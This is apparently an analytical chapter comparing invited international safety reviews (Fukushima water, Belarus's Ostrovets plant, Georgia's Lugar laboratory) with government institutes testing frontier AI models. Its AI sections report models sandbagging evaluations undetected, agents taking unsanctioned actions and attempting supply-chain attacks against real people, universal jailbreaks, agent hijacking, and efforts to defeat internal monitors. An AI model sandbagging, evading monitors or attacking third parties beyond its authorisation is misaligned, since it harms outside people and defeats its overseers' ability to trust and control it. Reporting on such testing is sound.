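The power of the opponents probably matters more than their number. The eight states that spoke against publishing aviation audits depended on foreign airlines, tourists or aid. The opponents of compulsory nuclear reviews included the United States and China, which nobody could easily pressure. There are too few cases to tell how much each condition contributes, but they suggest that reviews become stricter most easily when powerful states expect the penalties to fall on others.

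No good measure exists of whether people became less candid when reviews became compulsory, public or costly to fail. ICAO's auditors remained critical after publication began. In the full reports available in 2008, they faulted Belgium, Canada and Norway, among others, over how they reported accidents to ICAO. Indonesia published all 272 pages of its report although it had scored worse than the global average. But these states had chosen full publication, and the reports don't show what officials kept from the auditors.

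Penalties could reduce candour even when the findings stay secret. An American plant manager who knows that a low grade will raise the company's insurance premium has a reason to hide a fault from INPO. Penalties are likely to reduce candour less in aviation and tax reviews, where reviewers can check laws, licences and records, than in nuclear reviews that depend on staff admitting their own mistakes.

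## What rivals did when a state opened its doors by invitation

Japan, Belarus and Georgia each invited foreign reviewers while another government was accusing them of endangering it. The reviewers' findings were mostly favourable, but none of the three accusers permanently dropped its complaint.

A rival may want to know whether the host's claim is true, in which case good evidence would reassure it. Or it may benefit from the accusation, perhaps as grounds for a trade ban or as a reply to charges against its own conduct. Likelihood ratios describe what a government should believe after a report, but outsiders see only what it says and does in public. The best clues to its motive are whether it asks for something the host could supply and how it behaves once the host supplies it.

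### Japan's treated water from Fukushima

More than a thousand tanks at Fukushima Daiichi hold water that has cooled the plant's melted fuel. Tokyo Electric Power cleans the water with a filtering system called ALPS, which removes most radioactive substances but not tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. In April 2021 the Japanese government decided to dilute the water and release it into the Pacific. It then asked the IAEA to review the plan's safety.

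Japan and the IAEA agreed the scope of the review in July 2021. According to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association, it covered the safety of the plan, its regulation, and checks on independent samples. The IAEA's head chose the task force, which combined agency staff with outside experts (IAEA, *Fukushima ALPS-Treated Water Discharge*). TEPCO's *Safety review by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* lists members including experts from South Korea, Russia and China, which was Japan's sharpest critic.

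The IAEA did not examine in detail how the Japanese government had justified releasing the water over alternatives such as evaporation or longer storage, because Japan asked for the review after it had decided on the release.

In July 2023 the IAEA concluded that Japan's plan to release water from Fukushima was consistent with international safety standards and would have a negligible radiological effect on people and the environment. It added that it was neither recommending nor endorsing the release, which was Japan's decision. The release began on 24 August, and a return mission in October confirmed the findings, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA mission reaffirms safety of Fukushima water release*.

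China's foreign ministry objected that the July report did not reflect the views of all the experts on the task force, and the task force's Chinese member complained that the agency had finished it hastily. On the day the release began, China, which had been the largest foreign buyer of Japanese seafood, stopped all imports of it.

Some of China's objections concerned evidence. It argued that water from melted fuel was unlike the routine discharges of a working reactor, that the filters might not stay reliable for decades, and that the IAEA had relied on samples the Japanese side collected. The worry about reliability is reasonable, because no single review can cover the whole release. By August 2026, Tokyo Electric Power had released 172,700 tons of water in 22 rounds, but the amount in the tanks had fallen only 7.6%, to about 1.24 million tons (Japan Today's *170,000 tons of Fukushima plant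 treated water released in 3 years*). At that pace, the tanks would take more than 30 years to empty.

The complaint about samples was the easiest to fix. In September 2024 Japan and China announced that the IAEA would widen its monitoring so that China and other countries could take their own samples and test them in their own laboratories. In return, China would gradually resume imports. Chinese specialists began sampling the following month. In June 2025 China reopened its market to seafood from all but ten of Japan's 47 prefectures, saying that neither the international monitoring nor its own tests had found anything abnormal.

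China had asked for samples as evidence, received them and relaxed a penalty on Japan, its rival. The two countries were also trying to improve relations at the time, so the samples may have been the reason for the change or a respectable way to justify it.

The thaw lasted less than five months. On 7 November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, a legal condition for using Japanese forces. On 19 November Japanese media reported that China had again halted seafood imports, citing a need for more monitoring of the water. China's foreign ministry said that, after Takaichi's remarks, there would be no market in China for Japanese seafood. The IAEA had reported no problem with the water during the thaw.

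Sampling continued in February 2026, when representatives from China, Russia, South Korea and Switzerland helped select seafood for testing from a port in Fukushima prefecture. The IAEA published the results on 27 November and found them consistent with its 2023 conclusions, according to AiSeek's *IAEA Publishes Additional Monitoring Results for ALPS-Treated Water in February 2026* (2026).

Chinese state media did not soften their language. People's Daily Online's *Japan begins 25th release of Fukushima nuclear-contaminated wastewater into ocean* (2026) reported that the latest round would release 7,800 tonnes of water containing about 1.4 trillion becquerels of tritium. That is roughly 180,000 becquerels per litre before dilution, and Tokyo Electric Power adds enough seawater to bring it below 1,500. The article gave the total amount of tritium but not the diluted concentration, which foreign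 laboratories can check.

China seems to have been both a rival that doubts and a rival that gains from doubt. Its scientists kept collecting evidence while its trade policy followed the quarrel over Taiwan. The trade policy mattered more to Japanese fishing crews. In August 2026 the head of their national federation said that some countries and regions still restricted Japanese seafood and that lost markets had yet to recover fully (Xinhua's *Opposition remains on 3rd anniversary of Japan's ocean discharge of nuclear wastewater* (2026)).

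### Belarus's plant at Ostrovets

Belarus began building its first nuclear plant in 2013 at Ostrovets (Astravyets in Belarusian), about 50 kilometres from Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, supplied the reactors. According to L24, a Lithuanian news site, Lithuania's foreign ministry had been asking about the project's safety since 2009 without getting answers. Its distrust grew in July 2016, when workers mishandled the first reactor's pressure vessel and Belarusian officials confirmed the accident only after press reports.

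In 2014 Belarus offered to host an IAEA Site and External Events Design (SEED) mission, which examines a plant's location and its protection against hazards such as earthquakes and floods. Rosatom's *Belarus NPP* (2017) says that the mission lasted five days in January 2017 and that Lithuania had welcomed the offer. As the plant's builder, Rosatom has an interest in reporting that Lithuania welcomed it. If the account is accurate, Lithuania did not object to invited review in principle.

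Lithuania did object to the scope. A full SEED mission has six modules, and the host decides which ones to request. Lithuania's chief nuclear regulator said the mission to Belarus included no more than two, according to Lithuania Tribune's *IAEA didn’t look into Lithuanian concerns over Belarusian N-plant*. The reviewers studied whether the design could withstand external hazards at Ostrovets, but not how Belarus had chosen the site. Juan Carlos Lentijo, then the IAEA's head of nuclear safety, confirmed the omission on a visit to Lithuania and said Belarus had not asked for that part. "We don't have the means to push," he said, as quoted in Lithuania Tribune's *IAEA official*.

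The Belarusian energy ministry posted the mission's report on its website, and Rosatom announced that Belarus had addressed all the safety threats. Belarus's state news agency said Belarus had analysed every safety aspect when it chose the site, a claim the mission had not examined. According to Lithuania Tribune, Lithuania's foreign minister, Linas Linkevičius, accused Belarus of applying safety standards selectively.

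Belarus requested review modules that were useful to the plant but left out the one on the choice of site, which would have been useful mainly to Lithuania. Construction had begun three years earlier, so reviewing the site would have given the plant's engineers little to improve. Lithuania's main complaint, however, was how close the reactors were to its capital.

Belarus invited the IAEA several more times, including for a review of its emergency planning in 2018 and a pre-operational OSART mission in 2019. These missions gave Lithuania more information about how Belarus would run the plant, but no more about why Belarus had built it there.

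Belarus also agreed to a European "stress test", although it was not an EU member. European regulators had designed these tests after the Fukushima accident to assess how plants would cope with extreme natural events, a loss of power or cooling, and a severe accident. The topics were the same for every plant, so Belarus could not choose among them as it had with the SEED modules. The test still did not cover the choice of site. Regulators from EU countries visited in March 2018, and their report that July was positive overall, with recommendations for improvement.

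Lithuania asked Belarus to carry out the recommendations before starting the plant. Instead, the first reactor began supplying electricity in November 2020. The European reviewers returned in February 2021 and reported progress on the most urgent recommendations. Lithuania had stopped buying electricity from Belarus the day the reactor joined the grid, under a 2017 law.

No review changed Lithuania's position. Its reasons were partly political, since it was also trying to disconnect its grid from Russia's and did not want to depend on a Russian-built plant. But Lithuania also had a specific complaint about the site. The IAEA confirmed the gap, and Belarus could have asked reviewers to fill it. Because Belarus did not, nobody knows whether Lithuania would have accepted a favourable finding.

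Other governments did examine the choice of site, through a body that could raise the subject without Belarus's permission. In 2019 the parties to the Espoo Convention, a treaty on environmental harm across borders, found that Belarus had broken the treaty, partly because it had not properly justified choosing Ostrovets over other locations. The finding suggests that Lithuania's complaint was more than a pretext, though it does not show that the site is unsafe.

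### The Lugar laboratory in Georgia

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no system for checking that states comply. In 2011 France proposed voluntary peer reviews, drawing on FATF's experience, to fill some of the gap. *Voluntary Transparency Initiatives* (Espona, 2024) describes the six held between 2013 and 2022. As in FATF, peers examined one another, but without FATF's ratings, fixed schedule or public lists.

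The fifth review was of the Richard Lugar Center, a public health laboratory in Tbilisi, Georgia. The United States had helped build it, and a US Army medical research institute rented space there for a small team that included nine military personnel. Russia, which had fought a war with Georgia in 2008, accused the United States of developing biological weapons at the centre. In *The Russian disinformation attack that poses a biological danger*, Lentzos (2018) treated the accusations as disinformation that weakened the international norm against such weapons.

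In July 2018 Georgia invited every party to the Convention to nominate experts for a two-day visit to the Lugar Center that November. *Transparency visit to the Lugar Center, Georgia* (Lentzos, 2018) gives an unusually full account because Lentzos joined the team as an independent observer. Georgia set the terms and Germany offered to pay for travel. The 19 national representatives came from 17 countries, including the United States, Iraq, Myanmar and Russia's ally Kazakhstan. They chose a Malaysian defence official to lead them.

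The visitors could look around the rooms, ask to see documents and interview staff. They could not use their own cameras or take samples, and laboratory staff could limit access case by case if they explained why and offered an alternative. In practice the hosts let them into every room. The visitors toured the Americans' laboratory and offices, and four specialists spent three hours in the high-containment laboratory. Lentzos reported that the team was confident it had seen the whole site.

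The visitors met without their hosts and agreed a report stating that they had "observed nothing that was inconsistent with prophylactic, protective and other peaceful purposes". Its 11 paragraphs took nearly three hours to finalise because the visitors knew how governments would use them. Georgia had openly stated its own intentions at the opening, where its deputy foreign minister, in front of television cameras, called the visit a "tool to counter false media propaganda".

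This was good evidence of what the laboratory was doing in the week of the visit, but weaker evidence about earlier work, since Georgia had given 16 weeks' notice and samples might have revealed traces that a tour could not. Lentzos suggested that future hosts drop formal interviews, written questions and requests for geographic coordinates because they made a friendly visit look like an inspection, though a sceptical government would want to keep them for that reason.

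Russia declined its invitation, according to Civil.ge's *Russian military press bio-warfare claims, refuse to visit “suspect” Tbilisi facility*. Espona quotes a Russian diplomatic note from October 2018 complaining that a peer review created "an illusion of legitimacy and transparency". She does not name the review, but Georgia's was the only one that year. After the visit, Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the "superficial report" of "anonymous international experts" (Agenda.ge's *Russia grills NATO, US for supporting Georgia* (2018)). But the team's leader and Lentzos had presented the findings publicly in Geneva about a week earlier, and Russia commented on them at the event.

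JAMnews' *‘Infected mosquitoes from an American plane’* reports that Russia asked to make its own visit in 2019 and Georgia did not reply. In May 2020 Georgia offered to include Russian experts in another multinational team. Russia answered that a visit would make sense only if its specialists could enter every building and read any document, with no other country or international organisation taking part (InterPressNews' *Russian Foreign Ministry says Russian specialists should have access to all buildings*). 1TV reported that Georgia refused a visit by Russia alone because it expected Russia to use the visit for further disinformation.

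Full access was a reasonable request, although the 2018 team had already been inside the American rooms. Excluding everyone else was harder to justify as a way to find the truth. Extra witnesses would not have limited what Russian experts could see, but they could have contradicted a false account of it.

Nothing that Georgia offered changed Russia's position. *Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021* (Leitenberg, 2021) traces similar allegations back to 1998, 15 years before the Lugar Center opened. After invading Ukraine in 2022, Russia made such charges about Ukrainian laboratories and took them to the UN Security Council (Zanders, 2023, *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*). In September 2026 the Strategic Culture Foundation, a Russian outlet, was still alleging in *Активизация военно-биологической деятельности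 США на постсоветском пространстве* that the Pentagon used its laboratories abroad to develop weapons that target particular ethnic groups.

New disclosures can even help an accuser of this kind. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the US director of national intelligence, released material on American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, according to RFE/RL's *US Releases Taxpayer-Funded Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*. Raymond's (2026) fact-check, *The head of US intelligence has been pushing misinformation about Ukrainian 'biolabs'*, rejected Gabbard's claims about Ukraine. But Sputnik's *US’ Biolab Network Used to Target Enemies Worldwide* (2026) presented the release as confirmation of everything Russia's military had alleged. Georgia's government had already told the 2018 visitors that the United States paid for its laboratory.

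Russia may also have found it useful to keep accusing others because it faced an accusation itself. In 2018 the US State Department reported that Russia had not satisfactorily documented what became of its own biological weapons programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *BWC Meeting Stumbles Over Money, Politics*.

### Which objections evidence could answer

The table lists the accusers' main objections, including some that no host tried to meet.

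| Objection | What could have answered it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| China: Japan collected the samples | Samples taken by Chinese specialists | Japan agreed, China eased its ban, then reimposed it during the dispute over Taiwan |
| China: the filters may fail in later years | Monitoring for as long as the release lasts | Monitoring continues |
| Lithuania: nobody reviewed the choice of site | The missing part of the SEED mission | Belarus did not request it in 2017 |
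| Russia: visitors must see the American rooms | Access for a mixed team | The 2018 team saw them, and Russia repeated the demand in 2020 |
| Russia: the visitors were not credible | Russian experts on the team | Georgia offered places, but Russia wanted to go alone |

Most of these objections concerned a real weakness in the review, even when the government raising them had other motives. A host that dismisses them all as propaganda may leave a fault in its evidence that friendlier governments will also notice. The objecting government's motives become clearer only after the host fixes the fault.

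By that standard, Russia's conduct over the Lugar Center looks most like that of a rival that gains from doubt, because it turned down places on the team and then asked for a visit without witnesses. Lithuania looks most like a doubting rival, though Belarus never tested this. China met the standard in June 2025 but did not in November.

A government may also contain both kinds of people. Health ministry officials might want to know what a laboratory does, while foreign ministry officials want something to complain about. Evidence could satisfy the health ministry's scientists without changing the official statement, and outsiders would wrongly conclude that the evidence had achieved nothing.

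### How other countries reacted

A host that cannot persuade its accuser may still persuade the countries watching the dispute. Those countries decide whether to join a trade ban or support a resolution, so their opinion affects how much the accuser gains.

Opinion on Fukushima largely followed existing alliances. Britain welcomed the IAEA's report within days (Foreign Office, *IAEA Report on the Fukushima Daiichi ALPS Treated Water Discharge*, 2023), and the European Union lifted its last restrictions on food from the Fukushima region in August 2023. Russia joined China's seafood ban that October. South Korea is more informative because it is a close neighbour with a long history of disputes with Japan. Its government accepted that the plan met international standards but kept an older ban on seafood from Fukushima and seven other prefectures. A government may accept a review's findings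 and still face pressure from voters who distrust them.

EU governments took Lithuania's concerns about Ostrovets seriously despite the fairly favourable stress test. In December 2020 their leaders asked the European Commission to look for ways to block electricity from foreign plants that fell short of EU safety levels. Lithuania is an EU member and Belarus is not, so loyalty may explain some of this support.

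Georgia won over several countries with no obvious stake in its dispute with Russia. Iraq, Mali, Malaysia and Colombia were among the nine co-sponsors of Georgia and Germany's *Building Confidence through Transparency* (2018), the official report on the visit. Eight of the 17 countries that had sent visitors, including Kazakhstan and Italy, neither submitted nor co-sponsored it. That is not evidence that they doubted the findings, since all the visitors had agreed on them and Italy, a NATO member, had no reason to side with Russia.

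Other states doubted the method without accusing Georgia of anything. Espona reports that Iran warned of a "false sense of assurance" from such reviews and that Cuba questioned their value because they were entirely voluntary. China wanted voluntary measures to support a binding verification system rather than hinder it. These governments objected to the host's control of the review, so another favourable visit on the same terms would not have answered them.

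In November 2022, the Security Council voted on a Russian proposal to investigate the Ukrainian laboratories, which gave a rough measure of Russia's support. Only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Russia had not persuaded those ten, but they were unwilling to reject its request outright. Ukraine's laboratories had not been through a visit like Georgia's, so the vote does not show how much such a visit would have helped.

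### What three chosen cases can support

These disputes are well known because the accuser stayed dissatisfied. If a government reads a neighbour's report, finds it convincing and drops the matter, there may be no press coverage and no vote. The three cases therefore cannot show how often invited reviews reassure rivals, and they probably make such reviews look less successful than they are.

A favourable report from a respected body does not always reassure a rival, even when the accuser's own expert sits on the team. The Fukushima case also shows that a hostile government may ease a penalty after taking its own samples, and may bring it back without new evidence about the danger. We cannot tell from a single sequence of events why China eased the penalty or why it brought it back.

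All three accusers had other serious quarrels with the host or its allies, so the cases are weak evidence about rivals whose only worry is safety. A better comparison would include neighbours on good terms who disagreed about a plant or laboratory, and would record what the worried government had asked for before the reviewers arrived. Without that record, a government can claim afterwards that the review left out what it wanted to know.

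## Government AI institutes that test models by permission of the developer

Georgia let foreign experts tour the Lugar Center but not take samples. A frontier developer that invites a government institute to test a model allows something closer to sampling, because the testers set the model their own tasks and record what it does. They therefore rely less on what staff tell them than a nuclear review team does. But the developer still chooses whether to provide a model, and which one.

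Britain founded its institute, UK AISI, in 2023. The US AI Safety Institute opened in February 2024 as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. The US institute became CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in 2026.

### One round of testing

A round of testing starts with an agreement, such as the memoranda of understanding that OpenAI and Anthropic each signed with the American institute in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes a framework for giving the institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memoranda were not legally binding. A company could therefore withhold a model without breaking the law, though it might be breaking its commitment.

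The developer then supplies the model, often in an unreleased version. A public chatbot should refuse to help with a cyberattack, so testing only that version would show how well it refuses but little about what it could do. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently provide models with reduced or removed safeguards for this reason. The results describe what the model could do for the developer or for someone who got past its safeguards.

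It is harder to establish how long testers get with a model. NIST's announcement of the 2026 agreements gives no minimum period. Computing power can limit testing as much as time does. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated company networks with a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The model's performance was still improving when it reached that limit. It also failed to complete a simulation built around industrial equipment, but it got stuck on the ordinary office computers, so the failure revealed little about its skill with the equipment.

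A test is much better at proving that a model can do something than that it cannot. A model that fails to break into a network might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or better instructions, or it might have held back deliberately. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that when OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected.

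The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for more than hacking. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists studies of chemical and biological risks, of attacks that get past a model's safeguards, and of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. In July 2026 it also described efforts to defeat the monitoring systems that developers use inside their own companies, which goes some way beyond testing a finished product.

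The developer hears the results first. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) reported that the American institute would give OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on safety improvements and work with its British counterpart on recommendations. Other US agencies may also take part. NIST says that members of the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from across government, regularly comment on evaluations. NIST's agreements also allow testing in classified settings.

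Neither institute has published power to delay a release. A developer can disagree with a bad result and launch the model the next day. The White House has more influence. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reported in July that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But officials can do that with or without a test result, so an outsider who sees a model released late cannot tell whether it failed a test or the White House had some other concern.

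### How the American centre stopped publishing

The American and British institutes began by publishing joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and of OpenAI's o1 a month later. Anyone could read what the testers had tried and how the models had performed.

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, leaving few large American developers without one. It had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST said the purposes of the agreements included "voluntary product improvements" and giving the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition in AI.

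President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that asked companies to show powerful new models to the government before release. About a week later, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal story that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do.

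The order also called for a voluntary testing framework, which officials finished in August. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes it as a set of cybersecurity assessments, so it seems narrower than the testing CAISI had already agreed with developers. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed that the framework existed and that companies would come to a meeting about it, but gave no details of its contents.

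The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still declined to produce key documents. Outsiders therefore can see neither the test results nor the rules for testing. The report of an OSART mission may be confidential too, but anyone can read the IAEA's guidelines and see what the team should have examined.

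The centre was also becoming less independent of the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

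The Associated Press gave the fullest account in November, which ABC News published as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Two former officials said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, although most of the leading developers are American.

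Critics told the Associated Press that officials might now soften or withhold findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could be right, because a centre that the president listens to might persuade a developer to fix a fault more quickly, but a foreign government would have less reason to believe the centre's findings.

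The end of public reports did not necessarily harm the developers' own work, because they still receive the findings. There is also a good reason for some secrecy, since a report on which model is best at breaking into networks could guide criminals. But this is a weak reason to withhold everything, because UK AISI has continued to publish how well models attack networks and can leave out the methods the models used.

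### Britain's access, and who can cut it off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had studied more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, when it published its first report on trends. It works voluntarily with OpenAI and Anthropic. It also signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and added a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026.

UK AISI gives models open internet access and switches off some safety filters to find out what a malicious user might achieve. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, AI agents working on two of its hacking exercises took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. The institute published this itself in its *Incident Report*. The software developer Simon Willison quotes the institute's technical paper, which counts 19 such actions across 122 attempts. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 opened an account on GitHub, a site where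 programmers share code, and tried to win over the maintainer of an open-source project. This was part of a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software it relies on. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no harm.

Two months later the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), citing Politico, reported that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies".

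Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI around this time. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that this was the second time in a month the company had declined to submit a model. The July incident may have made Anthropic warier, but a request from its own government would explain a refusal just as well. Outsiders should therefore infer very little about the model from the refusal. Trade secrets create the same difficulty, because they give a host with nothing to hide a good reason to refuse.

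On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but it showed that British access depends on the developer's permission and on unwritten permission from Washington. A British law compelling OpenAI to submit its models might not have helped much, since the company would still have had to weigh the law against the wishes of its home government.

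UK AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Its earlier networks had included a planted weakness for the model to find, but the designers of this one reviewed its security and left no deliberate way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both models broke in on every completed run without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

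GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). This makes it very likely (95% confidence) that the model's true success rate under those conditions is above 78%. However, the conditions were favourable, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. The AI Security Institute also warns, in the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards switched on, as they are for the public.

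These results appeared almost three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, too late to help the public judge the launch. By then, OpenAI had already placed the model in its own highest category of hacking ability. UK AISI let people outside the company see the kind of evidence that could support such a claim.

| | CAISSI (United States) | UK AISI (Britain) |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers, subject in practice to Washington's approval |
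| Annual budget | $10 million | About eight times as much |
| Versions tested | Often with safeguards reduced or removed | Sometimes with safeguards disabled |
| Who learns the results | Developers and US agencies, partly in classified settings | Developers and the British government, with some results public |
| Public reports on American models | Stopped in 2026 | Continuing in December 2026 |
| Published power to delay a release | None | None |

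### Faults that developers fixed

Testing has led to repairs. In September 2025 OpenAI described two security flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that visits websites and carries out tasks for its user. An attacker could have used them to take over the computer the agent was using and to impersonate the user on sites where they had logged in. CAISI combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the model itself to build an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

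UK AISI looked for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports. OpenAI responded to some by changing its software and to others by retraining the filters that detect dangerous requests. It had given the testers help that an outside attacker would lack, including a version of the model that did not refuse requests and access to the safety monitor's reasoning. This is an advantage of friendly review, since a company would be unlikely to show that reasoning to an adversary.

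Anthropic reported a deeper change that month. The government testers had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. This one disguised the harmful text so that Anthropic's filters did not recognise it. The company restructured its safeguards to address the underlying weakness instead of blocking only that disguise. An OSART team looks for this kind of repair on a follow-up visit.

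These examples are in one respect better evidence of improvement than the IAEA's percentages, because the testers showed an attack working and the developer could run the same attack again after the repair. A reviewer who writes that a plant's managers should communicate more clearly has no comparable way to test the result. But the developers chose which repairs to describe, and their accounts do not list findings they left alone. The British government claimed more broadly, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025), that the institute was helping companies fix vulnerabilities before their systems came into wide use, but it did not say how many had been found and fixed.

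The developers might also have found some of the faults themselves, since they employ their own testers and hire others. OpenAI repaired ChatGPT Agent quickly, which suggests that it was willing and able to fix the flaws but hadn't known about them. Outside testers can help most in such cases.

Repairs to safeguards also do not last as long as repairs to a pump. In February 2026 UK AISI published an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks, including those from earlier rounds of testing, significantly better than its predecessor. Both reports can be accurate, because each repair makes known attacks harder but testers keep inventing new ones.

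### How the testing looks from Beijing

The Chinese government has little reason to treat CAISSI as a neutral reviewer. It is an American agency that examines American companies, partly in secret, and its stated purposes include understanding where the United States stands in AI competition. NIST mentions evaluators from across the US government but none from abroad. China took its own samples at Fukushima, and Georgia offered Russia places on a team, but the published American terms include no similar role for a rival.

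Beijing may also distrust the purpose of the testing. A team that learns how an unreleased model breaks into networks could use that knowledge to protect American systems, which was the White House's stated reason for wanting to test the model before Britain did. American agencies could also use it to break into foreign networks. There is no public evidence that CAISI's results have been used this way, but a rival that worries about it will not be reassured to hear that the testing was thorough.

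CAISI's tests are nonetheless quite likely to be thorough. Criminals and foreign spies could use an American model to attack American hospitals and banks, so US officials have their own reasons to want to know accurately what it can do. CAISI could be as strict with OpenAI as INPO was with the managers of Peach Bottom. But CAISI now keeps its criticism private, as INPO did, so Chinese officials cannot see how strict it is. As with WANO's reviews, they also cannot learn anything from silence about a particular American model.

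The findings the centre still publishes may look one-sided. In July 2026, weeks after the reported order to stop, UK AISI released a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. They found that it trailed the leading American models at hacking. The finding may well be correct, but a Chinese official would notice that CAISI had put its name to public findings about a Chinese model after it had stopped reporting on American ones.

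Britain is a somewhat more credible tester. It does not own the companies it tests, and it would suffer if their models attacked British networks. Some of its findings have been unflattering to the American industry. In 2026 UK AISI reported that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. But Britain is a close American ally, and the security centre that advised on Zero Energy belongs to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The US-first request gave Beijing a further reason for doubt, because an institute that fears losing its access might be tempted to hold back a harsh report.

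The tests also address only some of what a rival might want to know. A Chinese official might ask whether American models are dangerous, whether their developers control them properly, and whether the US military has something more capable. UK AISI's reports help answer the first question and, through the work on safeguards and monitoring, part of the second. Neither institute's published work on commercial models can settle the third.

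### Why published criticism still counts

A defender of the arrangement can reply that Beijing should pay attention when a friendly institute publishes bad news, because criticism from a sympathetic reviewer should move a sceptic much further than praise, as in the earlier worked example. The best example is UK AISI's finding of 28 September 2026 about GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI released the model on 3 September, it said Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra had received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

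UK AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This does not strictly contradict OpenAI's more reassuring account, because a model could behave better across thousands of ordinary coding tasks and worse in a hacking exercise where an attack would be useful. Without the British test, however, the public would have had only OpenAI's account. UK AISI published its finding four days after Politico reported the White House's request, when the institute's access to OpenAI's next model was in doubt.

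Such a finding can make later praise more believable. Suppose Beijing thinks UK AISI is equally likely to be candid or to protect American companies. Suppose also that a candid institute that finds an embarrassing fault publishes it 80% of the time, and a protective one 10%. When Beijing sees such a fault in print, its belief that the institute is candid should rise from 0.5 to 0.89. In the earlier example, the rival chose the scope but gave the reviewers only an even chance of being honest, so a favourable report raised its belief that the host was sound from 0.5 to 0.62. If the rival put the chance of honesty at 0.89 instead, the same report would raise that belief to 0.77.

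The gain would be smaller in practice because Beijing does not choose the scope. A protective institute could also publish a few faults that did little damage to look candid. The Zero Energy results are open to that suspicion. They are alarming, but a company that sells a powerful model may not mind an official report of its power. The September finding is harder to dismiss this way, since no customer wants a model that attacks other people's software without permission. UK AISI also had little to gain from publishing its own failure in July.

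Beijing may come to trust UK AISI because it reports that American models can break into well-protected networks and sometimes exceed their instructions, but those reports also give Beijing more reason to fear the models. To be reassured, Beijing would also need an institute with a reputation for publishing bad news to report that a developer had brought the danger under control. UK AISI could one day write such a report and have some chance of being believed. CAISSI cannot earn that reputation while it publishes nothing about American models.

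## Hired auditors and competitors as reviewers of AI companies

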